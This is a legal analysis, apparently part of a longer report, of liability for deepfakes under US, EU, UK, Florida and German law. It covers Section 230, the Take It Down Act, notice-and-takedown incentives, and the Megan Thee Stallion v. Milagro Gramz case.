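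He sued AOL as a distributor that had known of the fake and acted too slowly. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, writing for the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, held that distributor liability is only one kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 bars it as well. He also gave practical reasons. A service would have to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it, which the number of messages made impossible. Since it could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking one down, it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification". Anyone who disliked a post could send a complaint at no cost. Services would also have a reason to stop looking for harmful material, because knowing about it could make them liable.

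Justice Thomas questioned this reading in 2020, in a statement he issued when the Supreme Court declined to hear an unrelated case. He noted that Congress used the word "publisher", which the common law distinguished from "distributor", and that the same 1996 legislation punished people who *knowingly* displayed certain material to children. If Congress thought knowledge made a service culpable there, it might not have meant to make knowledge irrelevant to libel. The textual argument is respectable, but courts have almost always followed *Zeran*, and Congress did not overturn it when it amended Section 230 in 2018.

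The Lattimores' dispute with YouTube shows how this affects victims. Faith Jenkins Lattimore, a former television judge, and her husband Kenny, a singer, counted as many as 35 videos about them in 30 days in 2025, most of them speculating about a failing marriage and his sexuality. They allege in their complaint against the channel's operator, Willie Laney Jr., that an AI-generated female voice read the narration. They notified YouTube without success, the ABA Journal reported, and their lawyer called the laws protecting companies like Google the biggest obstacle. They could sue Laney because he was identifiable, but the elections director can't identify the person who made her video.

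### California's 72-hour rule and a promoted post

California's AB 2655 tried to restore liability on notice for election deepfakes by requiring large platforms to remove them within 72 hours of a report. The duty applied only if the platform also knew that the post met the statutory definition or recklessly disregarded whether it did, a standard close to actual malice.

Judge Mendez struck down AB 2655, California's law on election-related deepfakes on platforms, in August 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that he relied on Section 230 and gave no opinion on the free speech arguments. He said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". His ruling on AB 2839, which applied to the people who posted fakes, rested on the First Amendment. Congress could remove the obstacle to AB 2655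 by amending Section 230, but a new version would then face the First Amendment arguments that Bloomberg Government described, including the claim that the state was forcing platforms to censor their users.

A platform's software decides who sees each post, and Ken Taddeo-Waite's suit against X tested whether promoting a post affects the platform's liability. Taddeo-Waite, a Democratic candidate for Congress who represented himself, complained that X had amplified an anonymous user's graphic post and kept it up after he reported it. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Texas recommended dismissal. He found it "immaterial" whether Taddeo-Waite had told X that the post was harmful, and compared the algorithm to an editor choosing which articles go on the front page. Goldman, in *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber*, welcomes the ruling because he thinks it should not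 matter whether people make such choices by hand or build them into software.

One difficulty with the analogy is that a newspaper is liable for what it puts on its front page. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit took that view of TikTok's recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Most courts have taken X's position. If the Third Circuit's view prevailed, a platform that kept promoting the ballot video after the director's complaint would be in a much weaker position than one that merely hosted it.

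Platforms also lose protection when they help make the fake. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter describe *Bouck v. Meta*, a March 2026 ruling in a suit over investment scams on Meta's services. The judge refused to dismiss the suit because the claimants alleged that Meta's AI tools had written and illustrated the fraudulent advertisements. If they prove that, Meta made the advertisements as well as spreading them, and its knowledge of the scam may matter less.

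*Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* (Peng and Lee, 2025) would give immunity only to platforms that take reasonable precautions, including answering credible complaints promptly, labelling manipulated content and using detection tools. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) regards platform liability as unworkable while Section 230 stands, and would instead treat companies that build unsafe image generators as manufacturers of a defective product.

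### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. Congress has already required platforms to act on notice about intimate images. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets separate rules for people who post these images and for platforms that host them, and both rules cover real and fabricated images.

Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly" publish a digital forgery of an identifiable adult. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered by software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The prosecutor must also show that the adult did not consent to the image's publication and had not voluntarily exposed, in public or commercially, what it depicts, that the subject is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person depicted is a minor.

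The Act does not spell out what a person must know. Federal courts usually apply "knowingly" to each fact that makes the conduct criminal, so a prosecutor would probably have to prove that the defendant knew the image was fabricated. Someone who reposted a fake nude believing it was a leaked real one could then raise that belief as a defense, though an unattractive one. Prosecutors might instead charge her under the parallel offense for authentic images, whose knowledge requirement is met if she should have known that the person depicted expected privacy. However, that offense's heading suggests that Congress did not intend it to cover forgeries.

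The platform's duties start with a complaint:

1. The platform explains, in plain language, how to request removal. This applies to sites and apps that mainly host users' content or regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It does not apply to email, or to sites that mostly carry material their owners selected, which should exclude most newspapers.
2. The person depicted, or someone she authorises, sends a signed written request. She identifies the image and where to find it, states in good faith that she did not consent, and gives her contact details.
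3. Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform removes the image and makes reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
4. If the platform removes material in good faith because the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, nobody can hold it liable for the removal, even if the image proves to be lawful.
5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a platform that does not reasonably comply. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026).

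Peng and Lee point out that victims cannot sue under the Act, so the FTC decides which platforms to pursue.

The request depends on whether the woman in the picture consented, which she knows better than anyone. She does not have to prove that AI made the image, and a moderator does not have to work out whether she ever posed for it. A senator's bare denial that she took a bribe is much weaker evidence. Copying the 48-hour rule into defamation law would therefore require platforms to answer a far harder question in the same time.

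The Act's criminal offences exempt matters of public concern, but its duty to remove does not. A politician who sent a genuine nude photograph of himself to a junior employee could demand that a platform delete her copy, although it might be the best evidence of his misconduct.

### The enforcement record

The criminal provisions took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The first person convicted was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who used fabricated sexual images to harass women he knew. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years, longer than the Act alone would have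 allowed for a single forgery. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse, according to Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026).

Prosecutors charged two more men in May 2026. They allege that Cornelius Shannon posted at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography depicting about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez posted about 113 albums depicting about 50, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. In June the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which hosted hundreds of thousands of such images and videos, according to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. People who publish on this scale will struggle to argue that they thought the pictures were real. None of these cases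 tests how the law treats someone who carelessly reposted one image.

The known record of FTC action against platforms consists of letters. The week before the duties began on 19 May 2026, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. It then warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove the clothes from photographs of people. FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each company had failed to comply, which is an allegation, not a finding. In late September the FTC was still asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline. This record does not yet show how strictly the FTC will judge a platform that misses a request or rejects one it doubts.

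### Europe keeps the notice rule and may be going beyond it

The European Union kept the kind of rule that Wilkinson rejected. Article 6 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, protects a host from liability for users' content as long as it does not actually know that the content is illegal. In a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to keep its protection. A separate article forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload.

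Article 16 requires hosts to provide an easy electronic form for notices, on which the complainant explains why the item is illegal, gives its exact location and confirms a good-faith belief that the complaint is accurate. The complaint gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A woman's report of a fabricated nude of herself should meet that test. The senator's complaint should not meet it with only a denial, but might if it included the hotel's own recording. Under this test, hosts don't have to judge close cases, and complainants have a reason to send evidence.

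On 2 December 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided a case in which a website's prompt response to notice did not prevent harm to the victim. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site owned by Russmedia, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

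The Court held in *Russmedia* that the site was jointly responsible under EU data protection law for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, the operator of such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures to hinder copying. The operator could not avoid these duties by relying on the older EU rules on hosts' immunity, which the Digital Services Act has largely replaced.

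The ruling's reach is uncertain. The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which reserved the right to reuse and alter advertisements for its own purposes, and many social networks have broad terms too. Data about political opinions is also sensitive under EU law. If the same duties applied to every post, a network would have to establish, before publication, whether each user who described somebody else's politics had a legal basis to do so. Applying the ruling only to classified advertising sites would avoid that result. These sites receive fewer items than social networks, often charge for them, and can verify an advertiser's telephone number before publication.

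### False complaints and needless removals

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong incentive to remove too much. Suppose a post is worth a dollar to a platform, which is a high estimate. Deleting a lawful post then costs the platform a dollar, while keeping one it should have deleted may cost $53,088. If the FTC penalised every violation, the platform would save money by deleting anything with more than about one chance in 53,000 of being unlawful. If the FTC penalised one violation in a hundred, the threshold would be about one in 530. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on the Act, also thinks the deadline and the good-faith protection encourage fairly aggressive removal. David Greene objects that services have only 48 hours to assess material and must act before any court has found it illegal.

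Users have little recourse when a platform deletes too much. Taddeo-Waite also claimed that X had suppressed his own posts even though he paid for a subscription, and the magistrate judge recommended dismissing that claim under Section 230 as well.

Researchers have tested hosts by sending them bad complaints. For *How "Liberty" Disappeared from Cyberspace* (2004), Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, with a British and an American internet provider, then complained to both in the name of an invented foundation. The British provider removed the text almost at once, while the American one asked for a formal declaration under penalty of perjury. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom repeated the test that year with an 1871 text and ten Dutch providers, and seven took it down. In a 2011 study for India's Centre for Internet and Society,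 Rishabh Dara sent flawed complaints to seven companies, and six removed more than they had to.

These tests were small, and most concerned copyright, where a host rarely gains by resisting a removal request. In a larger copyright study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield sampled from more than 108 million removal requests, mostly automated ones to Google's search service. They found reasons to question the validity of nearly 30%, and in about 4% the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own.

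Evidence from Germany, however, suggests that platforms do not delete everything people report. A 2017 law required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%. But the fines were for systematic failures, so wrongly keeping a single post was less risky than it is under the American Act, and the figures do not show how many of the deleted posts were lawful.

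In the most relevant experiment, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 in the copyright group within about a day, and none of the others in three weeks. The images were of the same kind, but under American law a host that ignores a valid copyright complaint can be liable for damages, and no federal law then created similar liability for intimate images. The experiment covered one platform with a small sample, and it predates the Take It Down Act. Still, it suggests that a complaint with no legal consequence may achieve nothing, which is the best answer to Wilkinson's worry about excessive removal.

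The incentive to delete too much depends on how a law treats bad complaints and the people whose posts are deleted. The three main models differ considerably in this respect.

| Law | Time to act | What the poster can do | Consequence of a bad complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright law (1998) | "Expeditiously" | Send a counter-notice; the host restores the item after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | Damages for knowing misrepresentation |
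| Take It Down Act | 48 hours | Nothing under the Act | None under the Act |
| EU Digital Services Act | "Expeditiously" | Receive reasons, appeal to the platform, go to an outside dispute body | Platforms suspend people who often send baseless complaints |

The Take It Down Act has few safeguards against wrongful removal, which is easier to defend for intimate images than it would be for political media. A counter-notice process that put a fabricated nude back online unless the victim went to court would be cruel, and few lawful posts are at risk without one. An official who wants genuine bribery footage removed has much more to gain from a false complaint, so a notice rule for political or defamatory fakes would need a penalty for dishonest complainants and a way for the poster to object.

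Section 5 of England's Defamation Act 2013 is a useful model for liability that begins with notice. A website that receives a proper complaint about an anonymous post forwards it to the poster within 48 hours. If the poster does not answer within five days, the site removes the post. If she stands by it and supplies her name and address, the post can stay up and the site keeps its defense. The claimant can then seek a court order for her details and sue her. The procedure separates posters who will defend a clip from those who don't respond, and the website never has to decide who is telling the truth. It offers less protection to a whistleblower who has good reasons to stay anonymous.

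### Corrections by publishers and posters

Unlike a bookseller, a newsroom can't claim ignorance of what it distributes, because it selected the clip and knows what is in it. If notice were the only test, a producer who cropped out an AI label would not be liable until somebody notified her. For publishers, notice can only supplement another fault standard, whether actual malice or negligence.

Around thirty American states have retraction laws, which already give notice a role in liability. In California, a person suing a daily or weekly news outlet can usually recover only proven financial losses unless she demanded a correction within 20 days of learning of the story and the outlet failed to publish one within three weeks. North Dakota, Texas and Washington have adopted versions of a 1993 model law that rewards publishers for correcting their errors. Florida requires written notice before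 anyone sues the media, though litigants dispute whether "the media" includes a person with a social media account.

These laws reduce what a careless publisher pays, but they do not make an innocent one liable for ignoring a complaint. If the newspaper believed the ballot video was real when it published the story, in most states it could leave the story online without incurring new liability, even if the director sent it proof of the fabrication the next morning. Courts in those states judge the paper's state of mind at first publication, which leaves it with a weaker duty than the tavern owner had in *Hellar*.

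A legislature could close this gap by requiring a correction after proper notice, but the Constitution limits how far it can go. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because it took control of content away from editors. Justice Brennan added that the decision did not address laws that let people who prove a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. A duty to correct probably has to come after such proof. Until then, the publisher could refuse to correct and risk a court finding that the evidence it received was enough.

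The Digital Services Act's test for notice would suit publishers too. If the senator's spokesman writes only that the clip is fake, the station should add the denial to its story, which takes almost no effort. If he attaches the hotel's recording, the producer should have to watch it and correct the story if the recording shows that the clip is false. A weaker test would turn every denial into evidence against the press, as the Eighth Circuit came close to doing in Nunes's case. The law should also stop claimants from using a prompt correction as proof of a new publication. The jury in Eramo's case treated Rolling Stone's editor's note that way.

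The same duty would be easy to meet for people who post on their own accounts. Chris Cuomo and Benny Johnson both admitted their mistakes within hours, and a person who has read the proof that a post is fake can delete it in seconds. Reaching the people who already saw it is harder. A platform could help by sending the correction to every account that viewed the post, since only the platform has those records.

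Even a perfect correction comes after the damage has begun. Zeran was already getting calls when he first complained, and Russmedia's prompt removal did not remove the copies. If 200,000 people watch the ballot video on the newspaper's site, and 180,000 of them see it before the director's proof arrives, a rule that starts with notice makes the newspaper liable only for the last 20,000 views.

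## What ordinary sharers should have to know

Many people who watch the ballot video on the newspaper's site will send it to others. Unlike the editors, they did not choose it for publication, and nobody pays them to check it. If the video is fake, the law could treat them in three ways. Giving them immunity would leave the elections director to pursue whoever made the video. A knowledge rule would make them liable only if they knew it was fake. A "should have known" rule would hold them to the care a reasonable person would take with no newsroom and perhaps a minute to check.

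Existing laws already apply three different standards to sharers. American civil law gives immunity to people who repost something without adding to it, a British criminal offence requires knowledge, and Florida's statute on sexual deepfakes covers people who should have known.

### Why a bare repost is safe in the United States

Section 230 protects users as well as providers, and courts have interpreted "users" literally. In 2000 Ilena Rosenthal, who ran a support group for women with breast implants, posted someone else's article to internet newsgroups. It accused Terry Polevoy, a doctor who campaigned against health fraud, of stalking a radio producer. A fellow campaigner, Stephen Barrett, told her it was false and asked her to withdraw it. She refused, and both men sued.

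In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court ruled for Rosenthal. Congress had not distinguished people who actively repost from people who merely read, and the judges shared the *Zeran* court's fear that liability after notice would lead to needless deletions. They admitted that the result had "troubling consequences" but left any change to Congress. Rosenthal could not have been liable even if she had known the accusation was false.

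The New Hampshire Supreme Court reached the same result for retweets in *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022). A student had hacked a middle school's website and altered a teacher's page to suggest that she wanted sex with students and their parents. Another student tweeted a picture of the page, and others retweeted it. The teacher, Debbie Banaian, could not work for about six months. The court held that the retweeters were "users", so Section 230 barred her claims for defamation and reckless infliction of emotional distress (Justia, *Banaian v. Bascom et al*). It did not need to consider whether any of them knew the page was a hoax.

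The best argument for immunity is that ordinary people without lawyers will usually delete a post when threatened with a lawsuit, whether or not the post is true. An official who denies genuine footage could therefore silence sharers even more easily than they could silence stations. Each sharer also adds only a little to the harm, and the maker is most to blame.

But the director can't find the maker, and some sharers add a lot. In the 2024 election study, a small minority spread most of the AI-generated images. Immunity protects a person who reposts the ballot video to a million followers knowing it is fake as fully as it protects a follower who shares it believing it is real.

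Section 230 immunity does not block federal prosecutions, so the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions can apply to a person who only reposts. Section 230 does override inconsistent state laws, so that person may have a defense to a state deepfake statute.

### Added words and new uploads

Section 230's protection covers information that someone else provided, but not a sharer's own words. Courts disagree about how much she can add or change before she loses that protection.

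Two recent cases concern a genuine photograph of Denton Loudermill, whom police had handcuffed after the shooting at the Kansas City Chiefs' Super Bowl parade in 2024. An account on X falsely identified him as the gunman and an illegal immigrant. Richard Brattin, a Missouri state senator, reposted the photograph and added "@POTUS CLOSE THE BORDER". Another state senator, Hoskins, added a longer caption about cities that invite "violent illegal immigrants". In October 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss either case under Section 230, because each senator had written his own caption.

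*A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, accepts that the captions were the senators' own content but argues persuasively that Brattin's should not have been enough to remove the protection. "Close the border" is an opinion and accuses nobody. The false accusation came entirely from the post beneath it. If any comment could remove the protection, people would be safer sharing a fake silently than saying what they thought of it. Hoskins's caption is different because readers would probably take "violent illegal immigrants" to include the man in the photograph.

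Rulings conflict on re-uploading, which means copying an item and posting it again. In July 2025 a Texas appeals court considered the case of Chabot, a website owner who had republished a television station's article about Fred Frazier, a state representative, under a headline saying that Frazier had been dishonorably discharged from the police. According to Frazier, Chabot did this after learning of the article's mistakes and after the station had corrected it. The court held that Chabot had not established immunity.

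In May 2026 a federal judge was more lenient with WorldStarHipHop, an entertainment site. It had re-uploaded a video, first posted by an anonymous account, that suggested a man named Eizenga had beaten a young influencer. WorldStar put "CYCLE OF ABUSE" at the front of the caption, added the word "allegedly" and tagged the video "domestic violence". The judge thought these changes too small to matter and wrote that WorldStar had "created nothing". *WorldStarHipHop Gets Section 230 Dismissal*, also on Goldman's blog, doubts that every court would agree, and notes that the judge seemed to overlook that the company had itself downloaded and reposted the video.

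Applied to the ballot video, these rulings would probably work as follows:

- **Reposting it without comment** is protected.
- **Reposting it with "Arrest her"** should be protected, though the Brattin ruling makes that less certain.
- **Reposting it with "Our elections director shreds ballots"** is not protected, because the sharer has made the accusation herself.
- **Downloading and re-uploading it** may or may not be protected. A person who crops out an AI label first has changed what viewers see and has a much weaker claim to immunity.

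Senator Lee's "Powell's out!" was his own false statement, so Section 230 would not have protected those words if they had defamed anyone.

Losing immunity does not make a sharer liable, because the claimant still has to prove fault. The elections director would have to show that the person who typed the accusation doubted it, while a poll worker would usually need to show only carelessness. The result is odd because immunity depends on who wrote the words rather than who behaved worse. The poll worker can sue a neighbour who believed the video and repeated its claim in her own words, but she can't sue a man who knew it was fake and reposted it without comment.

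### Britain's offence of knowing falsehood

Section 179 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 created a false communications offence, in force since January 2024. Prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant sent a message containing information she knew to be false;
2. when she sent it, she intended it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to see it;
3. she had no reasonable excuse.

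Under the Act, the sender need not have written the message, so forwarding a private message or sharing another person's post can be an offence. Recognised news publishers are exempt. The maximum sentence is six months. The offence replaced an older one that covered knowingly false messages sent merely to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety.

Prosecutors' first prominent cases came from the riots of August 2024. Dimitrie Stoica pretended on a TikTok livestream from Derby that far-right rioters were chasing him. He admitted the offence and received three months in prison. It was easy to prove what he knew because he had invented the story.

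Police found it harder to act against someone who had repeated a rumour. After a man murdered three girls in Southport, Bernadette Spofforth, a businesswoman from Cheshire, posted a false name for the attacker on X and falsely described him as an asylum seeker who had come by boat. She added a remark about what would follow "if this is true", and later said she had copied the information from another post. Police arrested her on suspicion of stirring up racial hatred and of false communications, then dropped the case for lack of evidence.

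Neither case involved AI, but the difference between them would also apply to fabricated media. A person who writes "if this is true" is telling readers that she does not know whether it is. Those words might help prove that she had serious doubts under *St. Amant*, but they help her under section 179, because doubting a claim is not the same as knowing it is false.

The offence also does not cover leaving a post up after learning the truth, because the defendant must have known it was false when she sent it. If a friend replies to the ballot video with proof that it is fake, the sharer commits no offence by ignoring him, but she would if she shared the video again and meant to cause harm. Someone who shares a known fake to win votes or as a joke probably lacks the required intent.

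Under a knowledge rule, people can tell whether they are breaking the law. Nobody risks prison because a jury later decides she should have noticed a garbled sign in the background. This matters more in criminal law than in a suit for damages, and it is a good reason to keep section 179 narrow. But a narrow offence leaves people whose reputations are damaged by careless sharers to find a remedy elsewhere.

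### Florida's lower standard

Florida passed its law on sexual deepfakes in 2022 and has amended it several times. Florida Statutes' *Altered sexual depictions; prohibited acts; penalties; applicability* (2026) makes it a felony to promote a realistic fake sexual or nude depiction of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Promoting includes posting, sharing, exhibiting and advertising. The law applies only to someone who acts "willfully and maliciously" and who "knows or reasonably should have known" that the depiction was altered. Labeling the depiction as fake is not a defense.

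The person depicted can also sue for $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The penalties do not apply to companies that provide online services, but the exemption does not mention their users.

The statute therefore requires only carelessness about whether the picture is fake, but more than carelessness about spreading it. How much more depends on what "maliciously" means. Courts have defined the word in a related Florida cyberstalking statute as "wrongfully, intentionally, and without legal justification or excuse", which does not require spite. If the same definition applied here, a person who deliberately shared a fake nude she thought was real could satisfy it.

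### What Milagro Gramz did

*Pete v. Cooper* was a prominent test of the Florida statute. In December 2022 a Los Angeles jury convicted the singer Tory Lanez (legal name Daystar Peterson) of shooting the rapper Megan Thee Stallion (legal name Megan Pete) in the feet. Milagro Cooper, a Houston blogger known as Milagro Gramz, attended the trial and repeatedly told her followers that Pete was lying.

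In June 2024 a pornographic deepfake of Pete began to circulate. Nobody knows who made it. According to the complaint, *Megan Pete v. Milagro Elizabeth Cooper* (2024), Cooper had about 27,000 followers on X at the time. On 8 June she "liked" a post containing the video, which added the post to a public page on her profile. She then told her followers, "Go to my likes." In a YouTube video the next day, she confirmed that she had sent people there to see what she was discussing, and used a caption to ask whether Pete was "a professional victim". X hid users' likes from one another a few days later.

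Cooper did not upload or repost the video, so her lawyers argued that she had not promoted it. Judge Cecilia Altonaga, assuming that Pete's allegations were true, rejected that argument in February 2025. She reasoned that Cooper had exhibited the video on her page by liking the post, and had brought it "before the public" by telling followers where to look. The ruling does not settle whether a like alone would be enough, according to a Volokh Conspiracy post reprinted by ACSOL (2025), a group that campaigns on sex-offence laws. A like alone would be a poor basis for liability, since people also like posts to bookmark them or by accident.

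The case reached trial in November 2025, after a magistrate judge sanctioned Cooper for deleting evidence. Pete testified that she knew the woman in the video was not her but "felt defeated because the harm had been done", according to CBS News' *Megan Thee Stallion testifies in Miami for defamation trial*.

### The verdict, count by count

On 1 December 2025 the jury found for Pete on all three claims and awarded $75,000. The details below come from the *Verdict Form* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) and *Megan Thee Stallion Wins $75K in Defamation/Emotional Distress/Altered Sexual Depiction Case* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

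| Claim | What it concerned | State of mind in the jury's question | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Three statements accusing Pete of lying in court | None stated | $15,000, plus $1,000 punitive |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Cooper's "extreme and outrageous conduct" toward Pete | "Intentionally or recklessly" | $8,000, plus $1,000 punitive |
| Promotion of an altered sexual depiction | The deepfake | Acted "willfully and maliciously", and "knew or reasonably should have known" it was altered | $50,000 |

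The defamation claim concerned Cooper's description of Pete as a "non-credible witness", her remark that she could list things that "was not true", and her question whether Pete had been "caught trying to deceive the courts again". The deepfake was the subject of a separate claim, and headlines that call the case a defamation win over a deepfake combine the two.

The jurors did not have to say whether Cooper knew the video was fake or merely should have known. The verdict therefore shows that a Florida jury will punish a hostile commentator who points her audience to a fake sex video, but it is little guide to how the statute would apply to someone who shared one by mistake on a single occasion.

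The emotional distress claim is the hardest to reconcile with the Supreme Court's protection of speech about public figures. When Judge Altonaga allowed it to proceed, she considered the whole campaign together, including the deepfake, the accusations of perjury and the remarks about Pete's drinking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Megan Thee Stallion's Defamation Lawsuit Against "Online Personality* (2025) objected that this reasoning could also punish opinions and true statements, which the *Hustler* decision protects. The deepfake statute mostly avoids that problem because it covers a narrow category of fabricated images.

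### Was she a media defendant?

Pete had not sent the written notice that Florida requires before a defamation suit against the media, so the judge asked the jury whether Cooper counted as media. The jurors found that she was neither neutral nor impartial. They also found that she regularly published news or information, aimed to inform the public about matters of public concern, and worked much as traditional news outlets do. They concluded she should be treated as a media defendant.

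The next day Judge Altonaga declined to enter judgment on the defamation claim because nobody disputed that Pete had not given notice (Negussie, Ghebremedhin and Zaru, 2025, *Court rules judgment could not be entered against blogger on defamation count*). Her decision cut the award by $16,000 to $59,000, including $50,000 for the deepfake, to which the notice rule did not apply.

On 29 May 2026 the judge changed her mind. AllHipHop's *Federal Judge Reinstates Megan Thee Stallion's Defamation Claim Against Milagro Gramz* reports that she found Cooper had taken payments from Peterson's father, received information from Peterson's side before other outlets did, and sent material to help his criminal defense. HotNewHipHop quotes her conclusion that Cooper was "commissioned by the Petersons" to make the three statements and so was not entitled to notice. The amended judgment restored the full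 $75,000.

Cooper appealed to the Eleventh Circuit and, representing herself, asked the judge to let her delay payment. Complex reported that she described herself as a "self-employed media commentator, researcher and content creator". The judge refused in June (Seldon, 2026, *Milagro Gramz's Request To Delay Paying $75K Judgment To Megan Thee Stallion*). Cooper may have a reasonable argument on appeal that the judge should not have overridden the jury on her media status.

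In April 2026 Judge Altonaga refused Pete a permanent injunction that would have banned Cooper from sharing the deepfake and from making various statements about Pete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Megan Thee Stallion's Request for Anti-"Cyberstalking" Injunction Against Online Defamer Denied* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Altonaga called the request a "classic example" of a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. She also declined to treat the verdict as proof that Cooper had acted deliberately, because "intentionally or recklessly" could mean either.

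### The Section 230 question nobody pressed

Cooper seems to have had a serious Section 230 defense to the largest part of the award. Someone else made and posted the video, and she only liked the post and told people where to find it. If the students who retweeted the hacked page were protected "users", Cooper had at least as strong a claim to protection for the like. "Go to my likes" were her own words, but they contained no false statement about Pete. The WorldStar ruling protected a company that had done considerably more than Cooper did.

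Pete could have answered that the claim held Cooper responsible for directing an audience to the video herself, and did not treat her as its publisher. But the Florida statute defines promotion largely as publishing, exhibiting and distributing, which are the acts that Section 230 usually protects.

The February 2025 ruling did not resolve this. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the judge wrote that the two sides disagreed only about whether Cooper's conduct was promotion. At trial, Cooper relied on the First Amendment and said nobody had paid her to post about Pete, Local 10 reported in *Megan Thee Stallion's defamation case against Milagro Gramz continues* (2025). The $50,000 award is therefore weak authority for the view that states can hold ordinary users liable for sharing someone else's deepfake. A defendant who raised Section 230 promptly might win on the same facts.

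### Germany lets people rely on the press

A "should have known" rule for ordinary people has to specify how much they must check. German law does this for claims about public affairs.

Under German law, a person who spreads a damaging factual claim about someone else generally has to prove that it is true, and spreading one that nobody can prove can be an offence. In the 1980s a group of shareholders critical of the chemical company Bayer published a leaflet accusing it of spying on its critics and financing compliant right-wing politicians. Bayer sued, and the civil courts ruled against the group because it could not prove the accusation.

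The Federal Constitutional Court overturned those rulings in 1991. It held that private people who discuss matters of public interest outside their own experience may rely on press reports that nobody has contradicted. This protection ends once a report is recognisably out of date or withdrawn. The judges reasoned that private people cannot investigate as journalists can, and could hardly discuss the news if they had to prove every critical report they repeated. Journalists do not get this protection and must do their own research.

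Under this rule, a resident could repeat the local newspaper's story about the ballot video without liability until the paper corrected it or the director's denial became public. She would not be protected if she took the video from an anonymous account on X. The newspaper has the duty to check the story, and the resident may rely on it, much as American newspapers may rely on a wire agency.

The rule depends on whether people can recognise the press. A Florida jury thought that Cooper worked much like a traditional news outlet, and some of her followers no doubt agreed. Excusing them for trusting her would be perverse if the evidence showed that she was working for one side. A court could limit the rule to outlets with a named publisher and a record of correcting mistakes, though this would exclude some honest bloggers.

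### Whether intimate images justify a lower standard

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires actual knowledge of falsity for the offence of sending a false message, so carelessly sharing a fake image of someone taking a bribe is not enough. The Act sets a lower bar for sharing an intimate image without consent, an offence that covers an image that only "appears to show" the person. The sharer is guilty if she lacks a reasonable belief that the person consented, which means someone can be convicted for carelessly sharing a fake nude.

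The difference is justified because the two kinds of fake harm people in different ways. The ballot video harms the director only if viewers believe it. Pete told the court that she was hurt even though she knew the woman in the video was not her, and a viewer who also knew would still have watched a sexual depiction of her that she never agreed to. Florida therefore does not accept a disclaimer as a defense for sexual fakes, although a disclaimer on a political clip would remove most of the harm.

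This also affects what the sharer should have to know. The important fact about a political clip is whether the event happened, while for an intimate image it is whether the person shown agreed, and that matters equally for leaked photographs and forgeries. Florida's statute instead requires prosecutors and claimants to show that the sharer should have realised the image was altered. A sharer who reasonably mistook a fake for a leaked private video would escape liability under this statute, even though she had still wronged the woman shown. The British test would not excuse her for that mistake.

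A lower standard also does less harm for sexual images than for clips of officials misbehaving. Almost nobody needs to forward a sexual picture of an identifiable person to take part in public debate, so a cautious sharer loses little by deleting it. But if sharers delete every clip of an official misbehaving, they may suppress true ones.

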